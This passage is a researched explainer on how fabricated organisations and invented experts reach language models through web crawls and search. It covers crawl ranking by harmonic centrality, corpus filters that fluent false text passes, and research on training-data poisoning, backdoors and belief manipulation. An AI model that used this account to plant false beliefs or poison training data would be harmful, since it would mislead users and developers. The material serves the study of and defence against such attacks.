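# Fabricated entities in web crawls and the corruption of language models' factual knowledge

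## What a fabricated entity is and the two ways it reaches a language model

A fabricated entity is an organisation, person, product or event that does not exist but that some text describes as real. Suppose someone registers a web address for a nonexistent "Tarnwick Institute for Water Policy" and fills the site with made-up staff biographies, annual reports and a dozen footnoted studies. A user later asks a chatbot about the institute, and the chatbot replies that it is a research body known for its work on household water filters. This example is invented, but people do build such sites. A contractor set up the Hanover Institute for the Israeli government, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

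The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text and writes by predicting how a passage continues. The false description can get into its answers in two ways. The institute's pages may have been part of the text the model learned from, or the chatbot may have searched the web while answering and repeated what it found.

### Invented names and false claims about real ones

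When a page makes a false claim about a real thing, other pages contradict it. If one page puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a great many others put it in Paris. No page contradicts the Tarnwick pages, because nobody writes an article to report that an institute they have never heard of does not exist. Every page that mentions the name therefore comes from its inventor or from someone who believed the inventor.

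A reader can also check an impersonation of a real firm against the firm's own website, and the firm has a reason to complain. The DISARM framework, a catalogue of the methods that influence operations use, separates impersonation from fabrication. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0143.002* covers the fabricated persona, and its *Technique T0143.003* covers the impersonated one, where someone poses as another existing person or institution. The fabricated persona is a slightly broader category than the fabricated entity, because it includes a real person who claims a military career they never had. Some cases mix fabrication and impersonation. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the website of the International Burke Institute, which lists real experts who never agreed to appear.

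Researchers who study what models believe treat claims about unknown names as a separate class. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) labels them "Neither" statements, for which a model has no real-world fact to recover. The researchers generated new names from the letter patterns of real ones and discarded any that matched an existing entity, but could not guarantee that a given name was absent from the training data. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, sort false claims partly by date. Training text contains nothing that contradicts a claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where that text ends, but it usually contradicts a false claim about earlier events. Claims about an invented name are uncontested whatever their date. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that models settle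 conflicts between claims by how often each one appears, or by giving more weight to sources that look trustworthy. Someone who writes all the text about an invented entity controls both how often a claim appears and how trustworthy its sources look.

People can refute a fabricated entity only by pointing to missing records. In 2021, Chinese state media quoted a supposed Swiss biologist named Wilson Edwards, a case the DISARM Foundation lists among its examples. The Swiss embassy replied that it could find no registered citizen with that name and no academic articles by him. Before the embassy's statement, the only evidence against Edwards was the absence of records, which gives a model no text to train on.

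Fictional places such as Hogwarts do not exist either, but the text around Hogwarts mostly makes clear that it comes from a novel, while the Tarnwick site presents itself as fact. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fictional places because they probably appear in models' training data, even though claims about them have no real-world truth value. A fabricated entity also differs from a hallucination, which the model itself makes up. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists invented historical figures and non-existent court cases among its examples, and a model can produce these without any web page describing them. A user who sees only the answer often cannot tell whether the model made something up or got it from a web page.

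### How text becomes a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole common words or fragments of rare ones. In pretraining, the stage where it first learns language and facts, the model predicts each of up to trillions of tokens from those before it. After each batch, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Anything the finished model can state about Paris or Tarnwick without looking it up comes from those weights.

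Much of the text that language models are trained on comes from the web. A web crawl is a collection of pages gathered by a program that visits site after site and stores what it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, publishes a new crawl about once a month, free of charge. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages. Developers choose from a variety of filtered versions rather than training on the raw archive (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). The filtered pages and text from other sources together make up the pretraining corpus.

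Not all text on the web ends up in a model's final training corpus. The chance that a given piece of text does is called its inclusion probability. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that someone gets the text onto a page, that the crawler and text-extraction software pick it up, and that the filters let it through. A website's owner can easily put text on its pages, but still depends on the crawler and the filters.

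A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, typically by training it further on example conversations and on human judgements about which answers are better. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check this smaller body of data by hand, whereas a pretraining corpus is too large to verify fully.

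Retrieval happens later still, when a user asks a question, and does not change the model's weights. Software fetches documents, often through a web search, and places them in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before answering.

### The slow route and the fast one

Suppose the Tarnwick site goes up in January. A crawler may visit it within weeks, but its claim can't appear in a model's answers until a developer assembles a corpus, pretrains a model on it, post-trains that model and releases it. This takes months at least, and the model then states the claim as fact, without a source. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) also requires this lack of attribution in its scoring. A model counts as believing a claim only if it asserts the claim as its own knowledge, and an answer that credits the prompt fails.

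Removing the claim from a trained model is hard. Taking the website down doesn't change the model's weights or remove the pages from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl never alters its raw files once it has written them, and a developer may build a corpus from old crawls as well as new ones. A developer who finds the pages can delete them from the corpus, but this only helps the next model. Graf and colleagues note that repair may require retraining from scratch. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same expense for researchers who alter training text on purpose, because they need a full post-training run after every change to the corpus before they can measure its effect.

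Retrieval bypasses the training process, so a fabricated page only has to appear in search results, which can happen within hours. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) relays the story of a journalist who published an article about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first. Less than a day later, several chatbots were repeating it. Despite the blog post's title, training data almost certainly wasn't involved, because no developer crawls, filters, trains and releases a model in a day. Live search is the likely explanation.

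Data voids, an old weakness of search engines, make this easier. A data void is a topic with few or no reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the search results. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) explains that where mainstream coverage is missing, models retrieve from whichever sites cover the topic. An invented name has a data void from the start, because nobody had any reason to write about it before the inventor's site went up.

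A claim that a chatbot finds through search can quickly drop out of its answers if the page disappears or the search engine ranks it lower, unless other sites have copied it. Such a claim is also usually easier to trace, since a chatbot that searches can link to what it found and a suspicious user can follow the link. Turning web search off and asking again is a rough test of which route the claim took. If the chatbot still describes the institute in the same detail, the claim is probably in the model's weights, although a model may also improvise a plausible description from the name alone. A claim can also take both routes, since a page that misleads a chatbot through search this week may be in next month's crawl.

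### Poisoned documents, backdoors and belief

Security researchers call training data "poisoned" when an attacker has tampered with it. A broader definition is more useful for fabricated entities. Here, a poisoned document is any document in the training or retrieval data whose content would push the model towards a false or harmful output, whether or not anyone intended that. For example, a satirical site about an imaginary institute can mislead a model just as a propaganda site can.

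The poison rate is the share of training tokens that comes from poisoned documents. At a rate of 0.1%, which Zhang and colleagues use for most of their work, a corpus of one trillion tokens contains a billion poisoned ones. The same number of poisoned documents gives a lower rate in a larger corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rate or the number of documents matters to an attacker. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for a model trained on 12 billion tokens and 0.00016% for one trained on 260 billion.

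Much of this research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. For instance, a model might write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. A false belief about an institute needs no trigger, so it can affect any user who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues call the deliberate version belief manipulation. Testing can still miss the false belief because no tester thinks to ask about Tarnwick.

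"Belief" here means a measured tendency to assert, prefer or act on a claim, with no assumption about inner experience. Sutradhar and Roger similarly say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it does.

Researchers measure the tendency from either free answers or probabilities. In the free-answer method, they ask the model an open question and grade its reply. Slocum and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether each reply fits the false claim or the true one, and discard ambiguous replies. The graded replies are close to what a user would see, but the results depend on the judge and exclude replies in which the tested model hedges.

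The probability method needs no judge. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can compare the probability of a false completion with that of a true or rival one. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model gives a higher probability to "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Graf and colleagues average such comparisons over 20 pairs that were not in the training text. The method detects shifts too small to change what the model would write, so a measured "belief" may never show up in an answer. Wording also affects the results, so *Layer of Truth* (2025) tests the same fact in several formats, including direct questions and true-or-false items.

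An invented institute has no true counterpart to swap in. Nutter and colleagues get round this by asking about existence itself. They give the model an opening such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the two possible next words. For an entity *e*, the score is

*p(e)* = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")],

averaged over several phrasings and several system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's question). A score near 1 means that the model treats the entity as real.

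### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is that the model's answers present the fabricated entity as real, including details such as where the Tarnwick Institute is and who runs it. Someone may then apply for a job there or send it money, but there is little harm if nobody asks about the institute.

More is at stake when the model treats the institute as an authority on other questions. A user who has never heard of Tarnwick might ask whether a water filter is safe and get an answer based on a Tarnwick study. The user may not notice the institute's name, yet a false entity is now being used as evidence about a real product. The hot-dog article did this with a harmless subject, basing a ranking that included real journalists on an invented championship. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) uses the same structure to test models, with traps that include false claims, empty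 technical phrases, and invented experts such as a "Professor Eleanor Vance" of a non-existent Zurich institute.

Models can also become less accurate about entities unrelated to the false documents, including real ones. Nutter and colleagues use the term reality drift for a decline in how well a model separates real entities from nonexistent ones in this unrelated group. They measure the separation as the average *p(e)* over a set of real entities minus the average over a set of fictional or made-up ones, so 1 is perfect discrimination and 0 is none. The difference may shrink because the model assigns a higher *p(e)* to inventions that appear in none of its training text, or a lower *p(e)* to a real medicine or charity. They introduced the term for models that researchers had deliberately trained on large sets of machine-written documents, which were far more concentrated than a few websites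 among two billion crawled pages.

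## Where websites about nonexistent organisations come from

Most people who put a nonexistent organisation or expert on the web want either to win an argument or to earn money from visitors. Others have neither aim, but ask a language model for a staff page or an author's name and publish whatever it writes. Influence campaigns produce a few carefully made institutes, while people seeking advertising revenue produce thousands of sites on which usually only the writer is invented.

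### Think tanks made for an argument

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, the site that a contractor built for the Israeli government, began publishing on 6 August 2026 and put out over 100 reports in little more than a week. Many have titles that a user might type into a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?" The reports have footnotes, tables of contents and a neutral tone, but no bylines. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. It rated 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence.

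According to *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel*, the institute apparently has no legal existence in any jurisdiction, no physical address and no named staff. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* also notes that reporters found no established think tank matching it.

The site does disclose its sponsor, in a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page. The contractor, a New York production company called Piro, also filed the site with the US Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law that requires people working for foreign governments to declare it. A careful reader can find the disclaimer, but it may never reach a language model, because software that extracts the main text of a web page tries to discard footers and other boilerplate, as *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, explains.

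The evidence that Piro wrote the reports for chatbots is strong but indirect. Its filed agreement with the Israeli government does not mention influencing AI, and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the work was to put accurate facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel. But Piro's website advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and Rosenberg had promoted the firm's ability to influence chatbots on LinkedIn the month before. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing content in the hope that AI answer tools will cite or repeat it. In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media also infers this purpose from the site's appearance.

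One of the institute's own reports fits this reading. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compares how ChatGPT and Reddit's search tool responded to the same 20 questions. ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit's results affirmed it about seven to one. Whoever wrote the report was paying attention to what chatbots answer, but that alone doesn't show an intent to change the answers.

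Piro has received $900,000 from the Israeli government. If it delivered only the reports, that would be up to $9,000 each, far more than the text costs to generate. Israel has also hired Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, to create websites aimed at chatbots as part of a $46.5 million contract. According to Responsible Statecraft, a Drop Site investigation found several chatbots "successfully trained" on Parscale's sites. That wording is probably too strong, since live search could also explain the chatbots' answers.

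Sources differ on ChatGPT's role in the International Burke Institute, the site that lists real scholars without their consent. Brandt describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a research institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute, and that the articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. Most of the articles seem to have been copied from elsewhere on the web, as were 34 of the 36 in a sample OpenAI checked. One article on migration, taken from the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

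The institute's main product is an index that purportedly measures the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries and ranks Russia fourth. Few people saw the social media posts, but *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026) reports that the index and several of the institute's studies have appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts. Those mentions may affect language models more than the posts do, because they are on sites that readers trust and would remain online if the institute's own site closed. Brandt adds that, according to Meta, the operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting platforms.

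The institute may be partly real. It says that it "operates in Israel" and publishes original research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The false parts are its claimed affiliations, including a partnership that UNICEF denies.

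Evidence that the Burke operators wanted to reach AI systems is also much weaker than in Piro's case. OpenAI's report mentions neither training data nor chatbot answers as a target. Šlerka describes leaked documents in which the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, planned influence operations as early as 2024, the year before the institute's web address was registered. An institute with papers, experts and a ranking would impress human readers too, so its design does not show whom the operators wanted to reach.

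### Sites that exist to earn money

Advertising accounts for far more sites. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, began finding news sites with nonexistent reporters in early 2024. His list had about 75 sites in May 2024 and 1,000 in February 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 15,000 in French alone, plus about 1,500 in English and a few hundred in other languages, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,749 across 16 languages. The two counts use different methods, and neither is an estimate for the whole web.

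Manach looks at how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists, who owns the web address, and which other sites share the same advertising account. He doesn't use AI detectors, which he considers too error-prone. His checks are also better suited to fabricated entities, because they test the publisher and the byline directly.

Fewer than 300 operators launched more than 75% of the sites on Manach's list. Most are individuals or very small firms with a background in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages ranked highly in search results. About 100 of them run link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to gain ranking. Their first target was Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, which could bring a site hundreds or thousands of dollars a day. Manach says that two operators made more than $2 million in three months from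 a single English-language site.

Making such sites costs little by comparison. To build test data, He and Govindan had language models write new text for 1,172 websites, at about 15 pages each, on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page. Paid plans from commercial AI website builders, which also handle design and hosting, cost $20 to $120 per site. At these prices, an operator can publish thousands of pages that nobody reads and still profit from the few that a recommendation feed picks up.

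He and Govindan also looked at how such sites make money. They used a detector called Binoculars to find sites whose prose is mostly machine-written, then classified them by content and by the advertising code on their pages. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. Only 2.3% used mailing-list or newsletter tools, compared with 7.1% of the others. This suggests that the owners of machine-written sites care more about one-time visitors from search than about regular readers, and so have little reason to protect their sites' reputations.

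The largest group they found under one advertising account had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life, with over 290,000 posts between them. Each site covers a real subject but credits every post to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. Manach similarly found that half of the journalists on some sites of a large French internet media group did not exist. He has also found operators creating LinkedIn profiles for their invented reporters, so anyone who checks a reporter finds a second page that seems to confirm the first.

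Some operators take over web addresses that were previously used by others. In 1997 the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies was using an address that later hosted generic blog posts on topics from the weather to tattoos. Of the 2,470 machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches, 1,669 had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Many of those had long been unused or had shown only a placeholder. Old links to such an address may still work, so an invented author can receive attention meant for a real organisation.

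### Names that models invent again and again

A language model asked for a fictional expert tends to offer the same few names. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) sent 30 prompts each to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, asking for a made-up researcher, professor or author. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, appeared in at most 23%.

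Their main claim is that the names also appear in fixed combinations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two experts, 23% of its replies contained both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vasquez appeared in 60% of these replies and Chen in 30%, so both would appear in 18% even if their appearances were independent. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions combined, where the pair appeared in 26 of 270 replies, compared with about 13 expected under independence.

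Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for the names and found them on staff pages. An educational site lists Vasquez as a logician at MIT, beside Chen and an Amara Okonkwo, with a portrait in which a quill floats above the desk. A clinic's site presents Vasquez, Okonkwo and a Sarah Chen as its clinical staff, with photographs from a public stock library. A Spanish-language site about volcanoes, which predates language models, now says Vasquez spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo, a volcano in Central Africa. These examples show that the names have spread, but not how common they are, because Brzozowski and Chung searched specifically for those names.

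Only the choice of name is clearly accidental. A novelist who accepts "Elena Vasquez" from a chatbot has done nothing wrong, and a business owner may have published a website builder's sample text without checking it. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for inventing a clinic's therapists. The name alone is weak evidence that a person is invented, because there are real people called Elena Vasquez. Brzozowski and Chung searched for someone with the right name in the stated field and at the stated institution and found nobody, so they had to rely on the absence of records, as the Swiss embassy did in the Wilson Edwards case.

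Academic databases contain the same names, and there the deception is deliberate. Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that scholarly databases use to find papers. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 Zenodo records that cite two journals with no entry in Crossref, the main registry of journal articles. The records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026, at roughly 25 a day. The most frequent author is Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, even though Brzozowski and Chung searched by journal and not by name.

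Both journals have working websites. The Zenodo records assign genuine identifiers, which any database can collect, to invented authors in invented journals. Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, had indexed none of these records by May 2026.

Brzozowski and Chung counted pages on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, where two of the surnames that the models overuse appeared together. The count rose to 62 in April 2026. Combinations of comparable surnames that the models do not overuse stayed between 2 and 11 a month from 2024 to 2026. The rise began in December 2025 for the surnames associated with all three of Claude, Gemini and GPT. A new model release would have affected one set of names at a time, so the likelier cause is a wave of paper-writing tools built on several models.

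### From model output back to training text

Once someone publishes a name that a model invented, a crawler can collect it and a later model can learn it. The name Elara Voss may be an early example of a model's invention that people then published. Brzozowski and Chung cite the writer Max Read, who found no trace of the name before language models but found at least 62 Amazon books that have used it since.

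The evidence for the second half comes from earlier work by Brzozowski and colleagues, who studied models given extra training on text written by Claude. A "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" turned up in models trained on five unrelated subjects, because Claude had put her in the text for all five. An invented person had passed from one model into others through training data. However, that text came directly from Claude and never went through a web crawl or its filters.

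There is no sign yet that the full loop has made Claude use these names more often. The name Vasquez appeared in about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's replies, but in only 6% of Sonnet 4.6's. Brzozowski and Chung take this as evidence that Anthropic suppressed the name, but the decline alone doesn't establish its cause. The surge of academic pages is also recent, and pages from 2026 can't have influenced a model whose training text ends in 2025.

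A web address invented by a model can also start the loop. In phantom squatting, someone registers the invented address and puts a site there. A user who follows the model's false link then finds a page that appears to confirm it.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of how much of the web was written by language models range from a tenth to more than a third. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, it found signs of AI authorship on around 10% of all pages (The Next Web, *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of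 AI authorship*, 2026) and on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and put the share at about 24% in August 2026.

| Study | What the share refers to | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
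| Pew Research Center | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawled pages with enough text | August 2026 | About 24% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites with mostly machine-written prose | January to July 2026 | At least 20.9% |
| The Next Web, on Pew's data | All English-language pages | July 2026 | Around 10% |

The two figures of 35% describe new material. The others include pages that people wrote years ago, and a training corpus built from a crawl contains both. The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24% is harder to explain, since both sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and used the same open detector, Open Pangram. Language can't account for the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters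 of main text and used a statistical model to correct for the detector's mistakes, including the AI text it misses. Pew reported the share of pages that scored above a fixed threshold. These choices probably explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested how much.

Detectors also become less reliable as website builders change. He and Govindan's method detected nearly all the sites they made with the Wix website builder in 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026. They therefore treat their own 20.9% figure as a lower bound.

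The increase in AI text is concentrated on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues grouped web domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group and 11.6% in the highest. The two lowest groups accounted for about 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. A new site about an invented institute also starts with few sites linking to it, which places it among the sites where AI text is most common.

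### AI-written does not mean fabricated

None of these percentages measures fabrication. The sites with few links in Visokay and colleagues' sample include a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville. If a chatbot wrote the roofer's home page, a detector may flag it even though the business is real. A detector would probably make the opposite error with the Burke Institute, classifying much of its site as human-written, because most of the articles in OpenAI's sample were copies of existing work, much of it by real academics.

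Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each sampled page, and 50 people searched for evidence and labelled the claims as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. The researchers compared each month's share of refuted claims with its amount of AI text and found no significant relationship (correlation −0.19, *p* = 0.27).

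This is only mildly reassuring about false claims that a reader can look up. Each of the 50 checkers handled five articles, so the sample had at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month, and could easily miss a moderate increase in errors. The test has a more basic weakness for fabricated entities, because only refuted claims counted as errors. A checker who looked up the Tarnwick Institute's 2024 study of water filters would find nothing that contradicted it, and the right label would be "not enough evidence". The number of such institutes on the web could therefore grow without changing the measured error rate.

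None of these studies counts fabricated entities in a crawl. He and Govindan came close when they sorted sites into categories such as local businesses, many of them plumbers, heating contractors and clinics with a booking form. But they used a language model to assign the categories from example pages, a method that cannot establish whether a business exists. Brzozowski and Chung searched for known names, which finds only fabrications that someone already suspects.

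To count such documents properly, researchers would need to take a random sample of crawled pages, list every organisation and person named in them, and check each name against company registers, staff directories and other independent records. Even then, many small but real businesses and private individuals would be no easier to find in those records than invented ones. For now, the known cases show that people make these sites for different reasons and at very low cost, but do not show how many documents about nonexistent entities a model's developer is likely to collect.

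## How a web page gets into a training corpus, or is filtered out

Suppose someone puts up a website for the Tarnwick Institute with 500 well-written pages. Programs make nearly all the decisions about which pages go into a training corpus. The selection steps that developers have published check how a page is linked, formatted and worded, but not whether the institute exists.

### Which pages the crawler fetches

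Common Crawl has addresses for far more pages than it can fetch. Its database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, roughly ten times as many as a monthly crawl fetches, according to interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer in Baack (2024), *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*.

The crawler starts from a list of seed domains and explores outwards from there, as Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) explains. It mostly finds new sites through links, so it will usually miss a site that no other site links to. To choose among the addresses it knows, Common Crawl ranks each domain by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close the domain is to the rest of the web:

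*H(x)* = Σ 1 / *d(y, x)*

The sum runs over all other domains *y*, and *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links needed to get from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing.

For example, if twenty obscure blogs link to Tarnwick and nobody links to the blogs, Tarnwick's score is 20. If one newspaper links to Tarnwick instead, and 10,000 other domains link to the newspaper, the score is at least 1 + 10,000 × ½ = 5,001. Common Crawl (2026) likewise tells marketers that one link from a well-connected site could do more than dozens from isolated ones. The Burke Institute's mentions in reputable media could have this effect if they include links.

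A domain with a higher score is more likely to be included in the crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. The minimum score depends on the monthly quota. Common Crawl also raises the priority of addresses it has never visited, but this helps a new site only after the crawler has found it.

Common Crawl leaves out most domains in any given month. Player One (2018), in *New to Common Crawl*, asked the organisation's mailing list why so many domains in its link data were absent from the crawl. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, replied that the crawler fetched pages from about 30 million domains a month, while the link data covered about 90 million. Some of the missing sites blocked the crawler or did not respond. Others had not been discovered, were among some 350,000 domains excluded as spam, or ranked too low. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026)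 reports pages from 33.1 million domains, while Common Crawl's link graph for June to August contains 119.7 million. The proportions are similar to those Nagel gave, but the comparison is rough because the graph combines three monthly crawls.

허예솔 (2026), in *Inclusion check for an AI-native company domain (neogenesis.app)*, asked why a company's new site was missing from three crawls even though its settings explicitly allowed the crawler. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, answered that the crawler had seen no links to it. The site did have links on the code and AI model sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, but he said Common Crawl does not crawl those deeply. The site's absence proves little, because the site opened on 27 April and the last of the three crawls had ended on 23 April, according to Common Crawl (2026). Lindahl's explanation is better evidence because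 it describes how the crawler normally works.

A site captured in one crawl may be missing from the next. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, modelled the domains available to Common Crawl as a permanent core, present in every crawl, and an outer shell of domains that come and go. The model best fitted the crawls from 2020 to 2025 with about 40% of domains in the core. This figure is an estimate from a simplified model, but a new site with few links would almost certainly start in the shell. The crawler also returns less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a static site may appear in only a few crawls. A site that misses a month can still enter a training corpus through an older crawl, because developers can use those too.

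Pages can also enter a crawl through donated lists of seed domains. Researchers in Qatar gave Common Crawl a list of 30,000 Arabic-language domains, which ten native speakers had rated for accuracy and other qualities. Common Crawl kept 18,200 after removing domains that were poorly rated, unreachable or no longer in Arabic. People did look at the content, but each of them rated 3,000 domains within about four months, using a sample of 20 articles per domain. That is 60,000 articles per person, which leaves too little time to look up an unfamiliar institute. The researchers had also taken the list from earlier Common Crawl archives, so it could not have added a site that the crawler had never visited.

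Common Crawl now explains its ranking to people who want to appear in chatbot answers. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, presents a free guide for search marketers and warns that a site missing from the crawl is also missing from the model. This is too strong, because a site that Common Crawl misses may still reach a model through another source. Baack notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus built from several third-party collections and only a selected part of Common Crawl.

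### What text extraction keeps

Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it and does not run scripts, so it misses any text that a script would add. Extraction software then discards the boilerplate but normally keeps an institute's articles, because they are the main text of their pages.

Buying ordinary online advertising for an invented institute will not get its name into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script would have filled in a browser. When they loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held a separate embedded page whose text the crawler could not read. About 6% contained readable text, all of it suggested search topics from Google or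 stray pieces of code. The test left out sponsored articles, which publishers place among their own content and which extraction software would probably treat as main text.

### Filters for form, language and quality

The next filters apply simple rules and remove most of what the crawler collected. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives figures for Dolma 3, the openly published corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 38.7 billion left after this stage. Removing pages with banned words in their web addresses cut about 1%. Other rules removed documents that were very short or very long, had too few letters and digits, or were very repetitive. Together these rules removed 76% of the original pool. A language filter then kept pages that a small program rated as probably English.

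Other developers use similar rules. According to *FLUX* (2026), pipelines for Common Crawl share largely the same core design, although details vary. Google's C4 corpus, for instance, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark and dropped pages containing any word on a list of obscenities. An article about Tarnwick's water research, written in complete English sentences, would pass rules like these.

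Many developers then use a quality classifier, a program trained on examples to separate good pages from ordinary ones. For Pile-CC, an early filtered version of Common Crawl, the good examples were pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Other classifiers learn from Wikipedia. The classifier scores every crawled page on how closely it resembles the examples, and the developer sets a threshold. Baack quotes a warning from earlier research that strict filtering of this kind favours pages that only superficially resemble good ones. A fabricated report with footnotes and a neutral tone resembles good pages in this way.

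Text can score highly on a quality classifier without making sense, let alone being true. The clearest evidence comes from text that people publish to sabotage AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the output of Iocaine, a program that serves machine-made nonsense to AI crawlers, on the filters of an open corpus called DCLM. The language filter removed 93.9% of it and the rules removed the rest. But when the researchers gave the nonsense directly to the quality classifier, 89.7% of it scored above the threshold for keeping. The earlier filters removed Iocaine's output because of its form, and they would not remove fluent English about an invented institute for that reason.

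The same researchers checked 158 texts from Poison Fountain, a project that offers deliberately spoiled material to crawlers, and judged 69.6% of them defective. The filters of FineWeb, another open corpus, kept 27 of the texts, of which 23 (85.2%) were defective. With so few texts, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the filters removed defective texts more often than sound ones.

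Graf and colleagues added a false comment to a web page, saying that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page passed every filter. Its quality score was almost 300 times the threshold for its topic. The score partly reflects the rest of the page, because the classifier scores whole documents and one short comment changes little. The Iocaine result better indicates how filters treat a site whose pages are entirely false.

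### Duplicates and rewriting

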